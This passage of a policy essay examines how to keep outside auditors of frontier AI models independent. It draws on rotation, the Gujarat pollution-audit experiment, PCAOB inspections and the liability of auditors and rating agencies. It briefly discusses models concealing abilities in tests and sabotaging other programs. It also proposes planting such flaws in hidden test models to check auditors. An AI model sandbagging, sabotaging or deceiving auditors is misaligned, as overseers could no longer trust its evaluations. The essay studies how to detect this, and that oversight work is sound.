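Two considerations favour rotation. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite a theoretical model by Gietzmann and Sen in which mandatory rotation is worth its cost only in thin markets, where a few clients matter a lot to each auditor. The frontier AI market is very thin. A fresh look should also be more useful than in accounting, because a new AI auditor may bring a tool that detects flaws the old one could not, while American audit partners within a firm all use much the same methods.

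A developer could keep one auditor for several years and bring in a second firm with different tools for part of each audit. This would add a new method without losing the first auditor's knowledge. Any limit on how long an auditor can serve should be based on its time with the developer, not with a single model. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings on an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, but they treat a company's governance and safety culture as slower to change. An auditor's knowledge of how a developer trains, monitors and releases its models should therefore remain useful from one model to the next.

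### Alternatives to rotation

The Italian evidence points towards a fixed term that the developer can neither cut short nor renew. Italy moved in this direction in 2006, when it replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year term. A fixed term for AI auditors could be much shorter, perhaps two or three years, with removal only for proven misconduct. In the earlier example, two audits cost the auditor $5 million, so a two-year term would require a fee of at least $2.5 million a year instead of $2.25 million. That seems a modest price for removing the threat of dismissal. The developer could still obstruct the auditor by restricting access, so the contract would also have to specify the auditor's access.

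Another option is to make developers explain any change of auditor. American companies must promptly report a change, along with any recent disagreements with the old auditor and any unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. The outgoing auditor separately notifies the SEC. Lennox cites research showing that share prices fell when these reports mentioned a disagreement, so the rule does make opinion shopping more costly. But the rule didn't stop the practice, since his 142 suspicious dismissals all took place under it. Only about a fifth of the companies gave any reason for the dismissal, most commonly lower fees.

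For AI, such a rule would be cheap and worth having if the outgoing auditor could publish its own account without the developer's approval. A list of the auditor's unresolved findings would be more useful than the developer's reasons, because the next auditor could check whether the developer had dealt with each finding.

Cooling-off periods address the incentives of individual assessors, who have a reason to be lenient if they hope to work for the developer, whatever the audit firm's contract says. If a company hires a member of its audit team into a top financial post without a year's wait, American law bars the audit firm from continuing as its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, so that people who leave a developer don't immediately audit their own work. In a field this small, long waits would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing.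 Barring people from auditing any model they helped to build would exclude fewer of them and still cover the most serious conflict.

Caps on revenue from any one client would limit how much an auditor could lose by failing that client's model. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, considers a diverse client base the most important private incentive for good auditing. The evidence on large clients is less clear. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that local offices of audit firms were stricter with their larger clients, apparently because a scandal there would do more damage to their reputation. Among companies that might be in distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning. Concern for reputation has this effect only if scandals come to light, which is doubtful for hidden flaws in AI models.

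A strict cap on the share of income from any one client would also be hard to meet. EU law calls for special attention when an audit firm gets more than 15% of its income from one client. An auditor that earned its income equally from all six signatories of the White House Accord would get about 17% from each, which is already above that level. Only firms with substantial other business could comply, which would rule out most specialists. Requiring auditors to publish each client's share of their income would be more practical for now.

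All these rules depend on who can dismiss the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley moved that decision from executives to audit committees of independent directors. According to the American Accounting Association, shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, then returned to its earlier level. Lennox's data suggest one way this can happen. Independent members of an audit committee were more likely to leave after the committee disapproved of a dismissal that looked like shopping, either because they resigned in protest or because management removed them. A safety committee at an AI developer could protect an auditor only if executives could not replace its members.

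## Would it help if someone else chose, paid and rechecked the auditor?

It helped a lot with pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state's pollution regulator let economists take the choice of auditor away from factory owners, pay the auditors from a common fund, and send a second team to repeat some of their measurements. False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories began to pollute less. The scheme would be harder to copy for AI, because a second audit of a model's internals gives only another opinion rather than a repeat measurement of the same thing, as with smoke.

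### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could lose their certification for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

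Prices suggest that many auditors weren't doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in its sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people on both sides of the market said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

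The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
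- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeats backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the backchecks found levels above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

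The table covers eight pollutants. The last two rows are rough calculations from the study's estimates and assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a reading over the limit passed anyway | 65% | 14% |
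| Chance that a reading was over the limit, given a pass | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, so the regulator learned little from it. Under the new system, the ratio was about 0.14.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned and paid centrally, so the new system didn't work by attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, though. For boiler smoke, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

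About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the highest readings are capped.

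The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This was because more accurate audits changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power and water in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

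### Which change made the difference?

We can't tell from the experiment which parts of the new system mattered, because every plant under it got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor still has to cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work. Without backchecks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee without doing more work. And if plants could still choose their auditors, one known for leniency would win clients despite the occasional backcheck.

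The bonuses probably had some effect of their own. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But all the auditors under the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump.

Factory inspections for clothing brands and other buyers give some separate evidence about payment. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of suppliers' working conditions. Private inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the inspection. They also reported fewer when an inspector had visited the factory before, and when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male. The study was observational, so suppliers that paid for their own inspections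 may simply have run better factories. Still, the result on payment agrees with Gujarat's, and the result on repeat visits supports rotation more than the American studies of audit partners do.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL describes software that picks the auditor without input from officials or auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. The guidelines also require checks on auditors' work, according to Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But those rules leave fees to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to audits that the company assigns. If companies can still choose or pay their auditors, the national system will lack parts that Duflo and colleagues thought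 essential. Even the full set of reforms may become less effective over time. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing backchecks could start to collude with auditors.

### The ratings board that never opened

In May 2010, the US Senate voted to create a board, with investors in the majority, that would choose which credit-rating agency gave each complex security its first rating, but the plan did not become law. Critics objected that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for an official one.

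The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, was a compromise that told the SEC to study the idea for two years and then adopt the Senate's system unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never set up the board. By then the crisis was several years old and much of the political pressure had gone, while the rating agencies had as much to lose as before.

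Paying accurate raters more, as Gujarat did with its bonuses, or giving them more assignments is a decent answer to the objection about guaranteed work. This is easier with pollution audits, where a backcheck shows an auditor's accuracy within weeks, than with bond ratings, where it can take years to learn whether a rating was too generous.

### Inspecting the auditors

A milder reform lets clients keep choosing their auditors but has an outside body recheck the work. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, rechecks audits in this way. According to Liu and Matsuno's *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (2026), it inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It selects some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the audit firm cannot influence the choice. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers, interview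 staff, and publicly report cases in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion.

Some foreign governments barred PCAOB inspectors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used this to compare auditors of foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often than auditors it couldn't, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is less likely to explain the results because the two groups of auditors looked alike before inspections began.

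Other studies point the same way:

- DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors gave more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised more of their work. The additional adverse opinions went to clients that deserved them, so the auditors weren't just protecting themselves. Fees also rose.
- Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a first inspection improved foreign auditors' work even for clients without an American listing.
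- Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after public oversight of auditors began. This suggests that inspections made audited figures more believable to the people who used them.

It seems important that auditors not know in advance which audits will be rechecked. Large audit firms also inspect their own audits, and Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that staff can often predict which ones will be inspected. They work harder on those audits, then return to their usual effort after a good result.

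An inspector of this kind can tell whether an auditor did enough work, but usually not whether its opinion was correct. An article from NACD, an association of American company directors, cites figures on 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found deficiencies in about 31% of them, but only 37, less than 1%, led to a major correction of the accounts. The figures come from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, and NACD presents them as a sign that audit opinions are nearly always right. That may be true, but many errors may never have been discovered.

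Changes in the deficiency rate are ambiguous too. Liu and Matsuno split it into two parts:

reported deficiency rate = chance that inspectors find and report a deficiency × share of audits that have one

A falling deficiency rate can therefore mean better audits or more lenient inspections. The PCAOB's staff reported that audit quality improved again in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), and its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). If the new inspections are more or less demanding than the old ones, future rates will not be directly comparable with past ones.

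### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible payers for AI audits. They don't yet recommend any of these, because there is so little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment.

If investors or customers are expected to pay for an audit, each has an incentive to free ride. Suppose an audit costs $3 million and would be worth $50,000 to each of 200 hospitals. Together the hospitals would gain $10 million, but none would pay $3 million alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay and then read the result. An auditor can prevent this by showing its verdict only to subscribers, but then the public can't see it. Ratings from investor-paid credit rating agencies are still useful for comparison with those from company-paid agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies that had one rating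 of each kind. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But if an insurer pays for an audit, a rival may use the published result to offer the developer a cheaper policy. Insurers also have little reason to pay for information about harms their policies don't cover.

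An industry levy avoids free riding because no developer can opt out. But there are so few frontier developers that they could easily lobby together for a small levy or a friendly administrator. If the state pays, the auditor has no commercial client, but a government can cut the budget, protect a company it considers a national champion, or target one it dislikes.

A compulsory levy with a budget fixed for several years seems the best of these, as long as developers don't control the body that spends the money. The PCAOB works somewhat like this, since listed companies provide most of its funding and the SEC oversees it. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could pay for far more AI auditing than exists now.

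### An AI version of the Gujarat scheme

Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body could run an AI version of the Gujarat scheme. Suppose it oversees 12 major models a year and five accredited audit firms.

The body would first draw an auditor for each developer by lot, leaving out firms with financial ties to that developer. Gujarat assigned auditors for a year at a time, but Duflo and colleagues suggest longer periods where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client. A single two-year term would suit AI better. The body, not the developer, would also have to decide what the audit covers and what the auditor can access.

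The levy would pay each auditor a flat fee covering the full cost of the work, a little over $2.5 million a year in the previous section's example. If the fee were much lower, auditors might skip work, as they apparently did in Gujarat.

After the auditor filed its verdict, the body would pick one model in four at random for a second audit, which means three repeat audits a year. A different firm would do the second audit, using different tools and without seeing the first verdict. To save money, each repeat audit could examine a single claim, also picked at random, such as whether the model conceals its abilities in tests.

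Repeat audits should discourage lazy or dishonest work, but they can't show who is right when two auditors disagree, or whether both are wrong when they agree. To find that out, the body needs to test auditors on models whose flaws it already knows. Backchecks were a good enough substitute for such tests in Gujarat, but they wouldn't be for AI. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman with a similar idea, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

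A study of drug-testing laboratories shows why such tests should be blind. In the 1980s, the US Centers for Disease Control sent laboratories test samples disguised as ordinary patients' samples. Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985) that some laboratories missed most of the samples containing certain drugs, and that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

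Disguising a test is harder when the auditor works inside a developer's offices for months. In a practical test, the auditor would get several versions of a model without being told which one the public uses. The body's staff would have trained a flaw into some of them, such as a tendency to sabotage other programs. They would have given the rest a similar amount of harmless training, because auditors might otherwise spot the altered models from the traces that narrow training leaves. All the versions would stay on the developer's computers, but the developer wouldn't know which had flaws, so it couldn't tip off the auditor.

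Existing benchmarks suggest that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the batch should include some old model versions in which researchers later confirmed natural misbehaviour. Developers have such versions, since their own audits have caught models misbehaving during training.

This test would still not be fully blind. An auditor with complete access could compare the versions' weights, training records and usage logs and might work out which one is real. Hiding the records would keep the test fair but make the audit worse. One compromise is to do the blind part first, using only the weights and activations, and give the auditor the records afterwards.

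Any bonus for accuracy should depend on these tests, not on agreement with the second auditor. A bonus for agreement was safe in Gujarat because both teams measured the same physical quantity with the same methods. In AI, it would encourage auditors to report what they expected other auditors to report.

### What the scheme would publish

At a minimum, the body should publish three figures for each auditor. These are what the invented auditors from the first section would show:

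| | Independent auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: flawed test models that it fails | 60% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate: sound test models that it fails | 5% | 1% |
| Pass rate: real models that it passes | 89.5% | 98.1% |

The first two rows make it obvious which auditor is better. Together, the three figures also give an estimate of how many real models have flaws:

share of flawed models = (failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

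For the independent auditor, this is (10.5 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 10%. For the lenient one, it is (1.9 − 1) / (10 − 1), also 10%. Both answers are correct in the example, so even a poor auditor's verdicts would be useful if people knew its error rates. The estimate would be too low if planted flaws were easier to find than real ones. With only 12 real models a year, the estimate would also need several years of results to mean much.

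Telling a good auditor from a bad one takes less data than measuring an auditor's detection rate precisely. If each auditor sees 20 flawed test models and has to catch at least six to keep its accreditation, the independent auditor would fail about 0.2% of the time and the lenient one would pass about 1% of the time. But an auditor that caught 12 of the 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Twenty models is still a lot for an audit that takes months, so the body would need to collect results over several audits or use shorter tests.

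The body should also publish how often auditors disagree. If two auditors each have a probability p of failing a model, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

chance that they disagree = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Two auditors that each catch 60% of flawed models would disagree on 48% of those models if their errors are unrelated, and on 24% if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5. Frequent agreement could therefore mean that auditors are accurate or that they share a blind spot, and the detection rate would help readers tell which. Three repeat audits a year are far too few to estimate r, but giving several auditors the same test models would make an estimate possible.

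Detection rates for each type of flaw would be more useful than a single average, because a hospital and a bank may worry about different failures. The body should keep the test models secret and replace them often so that auditors can't tune their tools to the test.

### Should the government do the audits itself?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, argue that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive examinations of AI models, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. They compared nine American audit regimes, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and telecommunications. Public bodies were more involved where failures could seriously harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, government staff help design the tests and collect and judge the evidence. For radio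 devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the firms.

Advanced AI looks more like aviation on all four counts, and an audit of a model's internals is the most sensitive kind. A government auditor doesn't need the developer's next contract. It may also have legal powers to demand access, and staff with clearance to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits, security audits and output tests mostly to private firms under public supervision. They compared how governments divide the work in other industries, but didn't measure whether the resulting audits were any good.

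A serious objection to government auditors is that they might learn a lot and publish very little, which would help ministers but not hospitals or insurers. Brundage and colleagues say that public reporting on government assessments of AI is uncommon and limited, and that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more than most. A government that buys AI for its armed forces may also have reasons to keep a flaw secret. A law could require the public auditor to publish at least its verdict, scope and detection rates, even when the details have to stay secret.

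Skilled staff are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The British institute had over 100 technical staff, while METR had between 21 and 50 and Apollo 15 to 20. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. If governments hired that many people at once, most would come from existing auditors.

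Rechecking a sample of audits takes far fewer people than doing them all. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses about two person-years to test four claims. At that rate, auditing 12 models would take 24 person-years, and repeating a quarter of the audits would take six. A broader audit could easily need several times as many person-years, but an agency the size of the British institute could manage the rechecks and the blind tests while private auditors did the first audits.

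Delay is the hardest objection to answer, and it applies to assigned private auditors too. Choosing an auditor by lot, clearing its staff and preparing test models could take months, and developers replace their models quickly. The body could do much of this in advance by assigning auditors to developers before a model is ready and keeping the auditors' staff cleared throughout the term. But it can't prepare the test models early, because it can't plant flaws in a new model until the developer has built it. The body could run the blind tests on the previous model instead, though the results might overstate how well the auditor's tools work on the new one.

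## Would legal liability make auditors careful?

Liability would probably make AI auditors only a little more careful, because courts could rarely make a careless auditor pay for more than a small fraction of the harm. Developers could still choose their own auditors, but people harmed by a careless verdict could sue the auditor. Lawyers call this gatekeeper liability, because the auditor is a gatekeeper, an outsider whose approval a company needs. In accounting and credit rating, its effect has depended heavily on who can sue and for how much.

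### What a careless pass would cost the auditor

A threat of legal action works only if the harm comes to light, the victims can prove that the auditor was careless, and the auditor can pay. Proving carelessness also requires a standard of care, which describes what a competent auditor would have done. The auditor's expected cost is

expected liability = chance of harm × chance of proving fault × amount the auditor can pay

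Suppose an auditor skimps on its work and passes a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose also that the victims would have a 20% chance of proving fault and that the auditor has $200 million to pay damages, about as much as Goodfire raised in the two funding rounds described earlier. The auditor's expected liability is then 1% × 20% × $200 million, or $0.4 million, which is 0.4% of the expected harm.

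The auditor's limited assets reduce its expected liability more than the difficulty of proving fault does. If victims could always prove fault, expected liability would rise to $2 million. If the auditor could pay for all the harm but victims still had a 20% chance of proving fault, it would rise to $20 million. An auditor with $200 million also loses the same amount in a successful lawsuit whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to guard against the worst disasters.

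Even a 20% chance of proof may be optimistic. Accountants have detailed professional standards, and one common guide to them exceeded 1,000 pages by 1991. An AI auditor would have trouble defending itself if it had tested the wrong version of a model or ignored an alarm. But a careful auditor can also miss a flaw with current tools, so a wrong verdict alone would be weak evidence of carelessness.

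### Who can sue an auditor?

The best-known American case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth just over $1 million when it was insolvent. A Stern employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the accountants never checked the entry against the company's other records. They gave Stern 32 copies of the certificate, knowing Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing one of the copies and lost it when Stern went bankrupt.

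The court agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but it threw out the jury's award of $187,576 for negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, which includes pretending to know something. Cardozo contrasted the case with an earlier one in which public weighers certified the wrong weight for a load of beans. They had to compensate the buyer because the whole purpose of the certificate was to inform that buyer.

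American courts later split over which third parties could sue a careless auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court counted at least nine states that stayed close to *Ultramares*. The highest courts of three others had endorsed suits by anyone whose reliance on the audit was foreseeable. A larger number of states followed a middle rule, under which a careless auditor is liable to the limited group it meant to inform, or knew its client meant to inform, about a particular kind of transaction.

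California adopted the middle rule in a case about Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt months after its auditor approved accounts showing a small profit. The investors' expert listed more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and thought the company had lost over $3 million. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million under the foreseeability rule, but the California Supreme Court rejected that rule. The court worried that an auditor's liability could be far out of proportion to its fault, since the client has usually gone bankrupt and the auditor is the only defendant left with money. It also thought that investors could protect themselves by contract, and that wider liability was more likely to make audits scarcer and more expensive than to make them more accurate.

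If courts treated AI auditors the same way, an auditor that carelessly prepared a report for a named insurer could be liable to that insurer. If it published the same verdict for everyone, most readers would have no claim. A patient harmed by the model would have an even weaker claim, because the middle rule covers losses from relying on a report and the patient probably never read it. But both cases were about lost money. Cardozo distinguished careless words from physical dangers such as badly made products, and it isn't obvious which a certified model would resemble if it injured someone.

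One of the California court's concerns applies less to AI. A frontier developer usually has far more money than its auditor, so victims would sue the developer first. The case for letting them sue the auditor too therefore depends more on deterring careless audits than on compensating victims.

Federal securities law is stricter with auditors but limits what they can owe. A company files a registration statement before selling securities to the public. If part of the statement is misleading, investors can sue a professional who agreed to be named as having certified that part. The professional escapes liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe that the part was accurate. Damages can't exceed what the investor lost or the size of the offering. A law on AI audits could likewise list who may sue, make the auditor prove that it took care, and limit damages.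 That burden of proof seems sensible because the auditor has the records of its own work.

Rating agencies also argued that their ratings were opinions, protected as free speech by the US Constitution. This defence required investors to prove that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, which stopped most lawsuits before trial. The defence failed in 2009 in a case brought by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and others over an investment vehicle called Cheyne, and Moody's shares fell by 7%. *The Changing Landscape For Credit Rating Agencies*, by Gass, Kim and Twiss, quotes the court's reasoning that an agency loses this protection when it gives a rating only to a select group of investors. ABC News' *Ruling* reports that Judge Shira Scheindlin also said a rating could be challenged if it had no basis in fact.

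Only the fraud claim against the agencies survived, according to InsureReinsure. Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm, says the agencies settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial was due. So the courts never decided whether these ratings were fraudulent.

Both this ruling and *Ultramares* give an auditor more protection when it writes for the general public than when it writes for a few named readers. An AI auditor would therefore face the least legal risk for its public verdicts. It would be better if those carried the most risk, since an insurer that commissions a private report can negotiate its own terms with the auditor and the public can't.

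### When the rating agencies refused

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to make rating agencies liable in the same way as auditors. The Act repealed a rule that had let companies include ratings in registration statements without naming the agencies as experts. From 22 July 2010, a company needed an agency's consent to include its rating, and investors could sue an agency that consented.

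S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. This caused an immediate problem for asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from a pool of loans. SEC rules required sellers to disclose any rating that a sale depended on, which they couldn't do without the agencies' consent. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* (2010) describes how the withdrawal derailed a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by Ford car loans.

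On the day of the repeal, the SEC announced that sellers could leave out the ratings for six months (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*), and Ford went ahead with its sale. The agencies were still refusing in November, so SEC staff extended the exemption "pending further notice" to let registered sales continue (*Ford Motor Credit Company LLC*, 2010). Ordinary corporate bonds were largely unaffected because their sellers didn't have to include ratings.

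The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undermining Congress's intent to make the agencies liable. More than eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other signatories were still asking the SEC to end the exemption.

AI auditors might be able to do the same. If a law required every frontier model to have an audit and also made auditors liable, the few qualified auditors could all decline the work. The government would then have to give up either the audits or the liability. It could make this less likely by attaching liability to every audit opinion, whether or not the auditor agrees to be named, so that auditors could avoid liability only by not auditing. Some might still stop auditing, especially nonprofits, which don't earn large profits to justify the risk.

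### Did the threat of lawsuits improve ratings?

Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue over ratings they considered fraudulent. They now only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, not that it knew the rating was false. The law gave the SEC stronger powers to punish inaccurate ratings.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, examined 26,625 corporate bond rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012. After accounting for companies' finances, they found that the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the Dodd-Frank Act as before it. The odds of a false warning, which they defined as a rating below investment grade for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

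Downgrades also seemed to become less informative. When an agency downgraded a bond, its price fell by an average of 1.02% before the law and 0.65% after it. Share prices fell by 2.46% before and 1.25% after. Investors apparently suspected that some downgrades were meant to protect the agency.

These effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that Moody's and S&P had more reason to be cautious there because they had more future profit to protect. This fits Becker and Milbourn's finding that the two agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch was a serious rival.

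The study has some weaknesses. Few bonds rated below investment grade default within a year, so nearly all such ratings count as false warnings. The results were similar with a two-year limit, which is still short. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% as the economy recovered, so the reported increase depends on the statistical controls. The period before the law also included the financial crisis, when a downgrade may have been especially alarming.

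*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2023) deals with the last problem by separating the years before the crisis from the crisis itself. It covers 1,180 rating events from 2003 to 2014. After Dodd-Frank, downgrades of simple bonds moved prices by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more than before the crisis. The effect of downgrades on the prices of complex bonds, such as those of banks or of companies with many lines of business, did not change significantly.

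The explanation Jankowitsch and colleagues give is that investigating a complex company costs more, so the same legal pressure may not be enough to make an agency do it. They also cite a 2020 study in which Toscano found that ratings became more informative after the law.

*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that after the law, agencies waited for more quarters of good accounts before raising a rating, and the bonds they upgraded were less likely to default or lose the higher rating. The law had little effect on decisions to downgrade. One would hope for roughly this pattern from liability, since an upgrade is the kind of statement that could get an agency sued.

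The evidence is mixed, and it doesn't isolate the effect of liability, because Dodd-Frank also strengthened the SEC and began to remove ratings from financial rules. The threat of lawsuits may well make raters check more before giving a favourable rating, but it seems to work best when checking is cheap. That is discouraging for AI, because auditing a model's internals is expensive and often inconclusive.

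### Why auditors might warn about everything

A credit rating agency may be sued if it gives a good rating to a company that later defaults, but investors have little reason to sue over a bad rating for a company that survives. The agency can therefore protect itself by rating every company pessimistically.

An AI auditor could respond the same way. In the running example, suppose fear of lawsuits makes the independent auditor pass only 450 of the 900 sound models instead of 855, and 15 of the 100 flawed ones instead of 40. The chance that a passed model has a flaw falls slightly, from 4.5% to 3.2%. But the chance that a failed model has a flaw drops from 57% to 16%, because the auditor now fails 450 sound models instead of 45. An insurer could still rely on a pass but would have little reason to investigate a fail.

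Developers would also learn to ignore failing results from such an auditor, just as investors reacted less to downgrades. This could be dangerous if one of those results was a real warning of sabotage.

Auditors can also protect themselves with caveats. An auditor could end every report by warning that "current methods cannot rule out hidden deception". The warning would be true, but it would appear in reports on sound and flawed models alike, so it would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Useful caveats differ from one audit to another. A report might, for example, list the records the developer refused to provide.

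Auditors can also protect themselves by limiting who reads the report. Under California's middle rule, an auditor that agrees to inform only one bank isn't liable to other lenders who get the report from its client. An AI auditor worried about lawsuits might therefore insist that the developer keep the findings private, which would leave the public with less information than before.

The developer could provide some counterweight by suing an auditor that carelessly fails its system. Cardozo noted that accountants owe their own client a contractual duty of care. But this would help only if the audit contract didn't waive the developer's right to sue, and a powerful developer could use that right to intimidate an auditor whose failing verdict was correct.

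Defensive ratings can also harm the companies that receive them. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that after the law passed, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings. They attribute this to fear of a further downgrade. Careful AI developers might likewise hold back useful models if they expected auditors to fail almost every model.

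### Comparing liability rules

Under a negligence rule, an auditor pays damages only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays whenever a model it passed causes harm, even if the audit was careful. Either rule can include a limit on damages or a requirement to buy insurance.

Suppose careful work would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. That would be worth $50 million to society. The table shows how much the auditor would save by being careful, assuming courts never find a careful auditor negligent, victims can prove a careless auditor's fault 20% of the time, and insurers can tell careful auditors from careless ones and charge each its expected liability.

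| Rule | Most that victims can collect | Expected cost if careless | Expected cost if careful | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200 million | $0.4 million | 0 | $0.4 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Negligence, with damages capped at ten times a $2.5 million fee | $25 million | $0.05 million | 0 | $0.05 million |
| Negligence, with compulsory insurance | $1 billion | $2 million | 0 | $2 million |
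| Strict liability, with compulsory insurance | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

None of these savings comes close to $50 million, but a rule makes careful work worthwhile if it saves the auditor more than the extra work costs. If careful work cost an additional $1.5 million, only two of the five rules, the ones with compulsory insurance, would make it worth doing.

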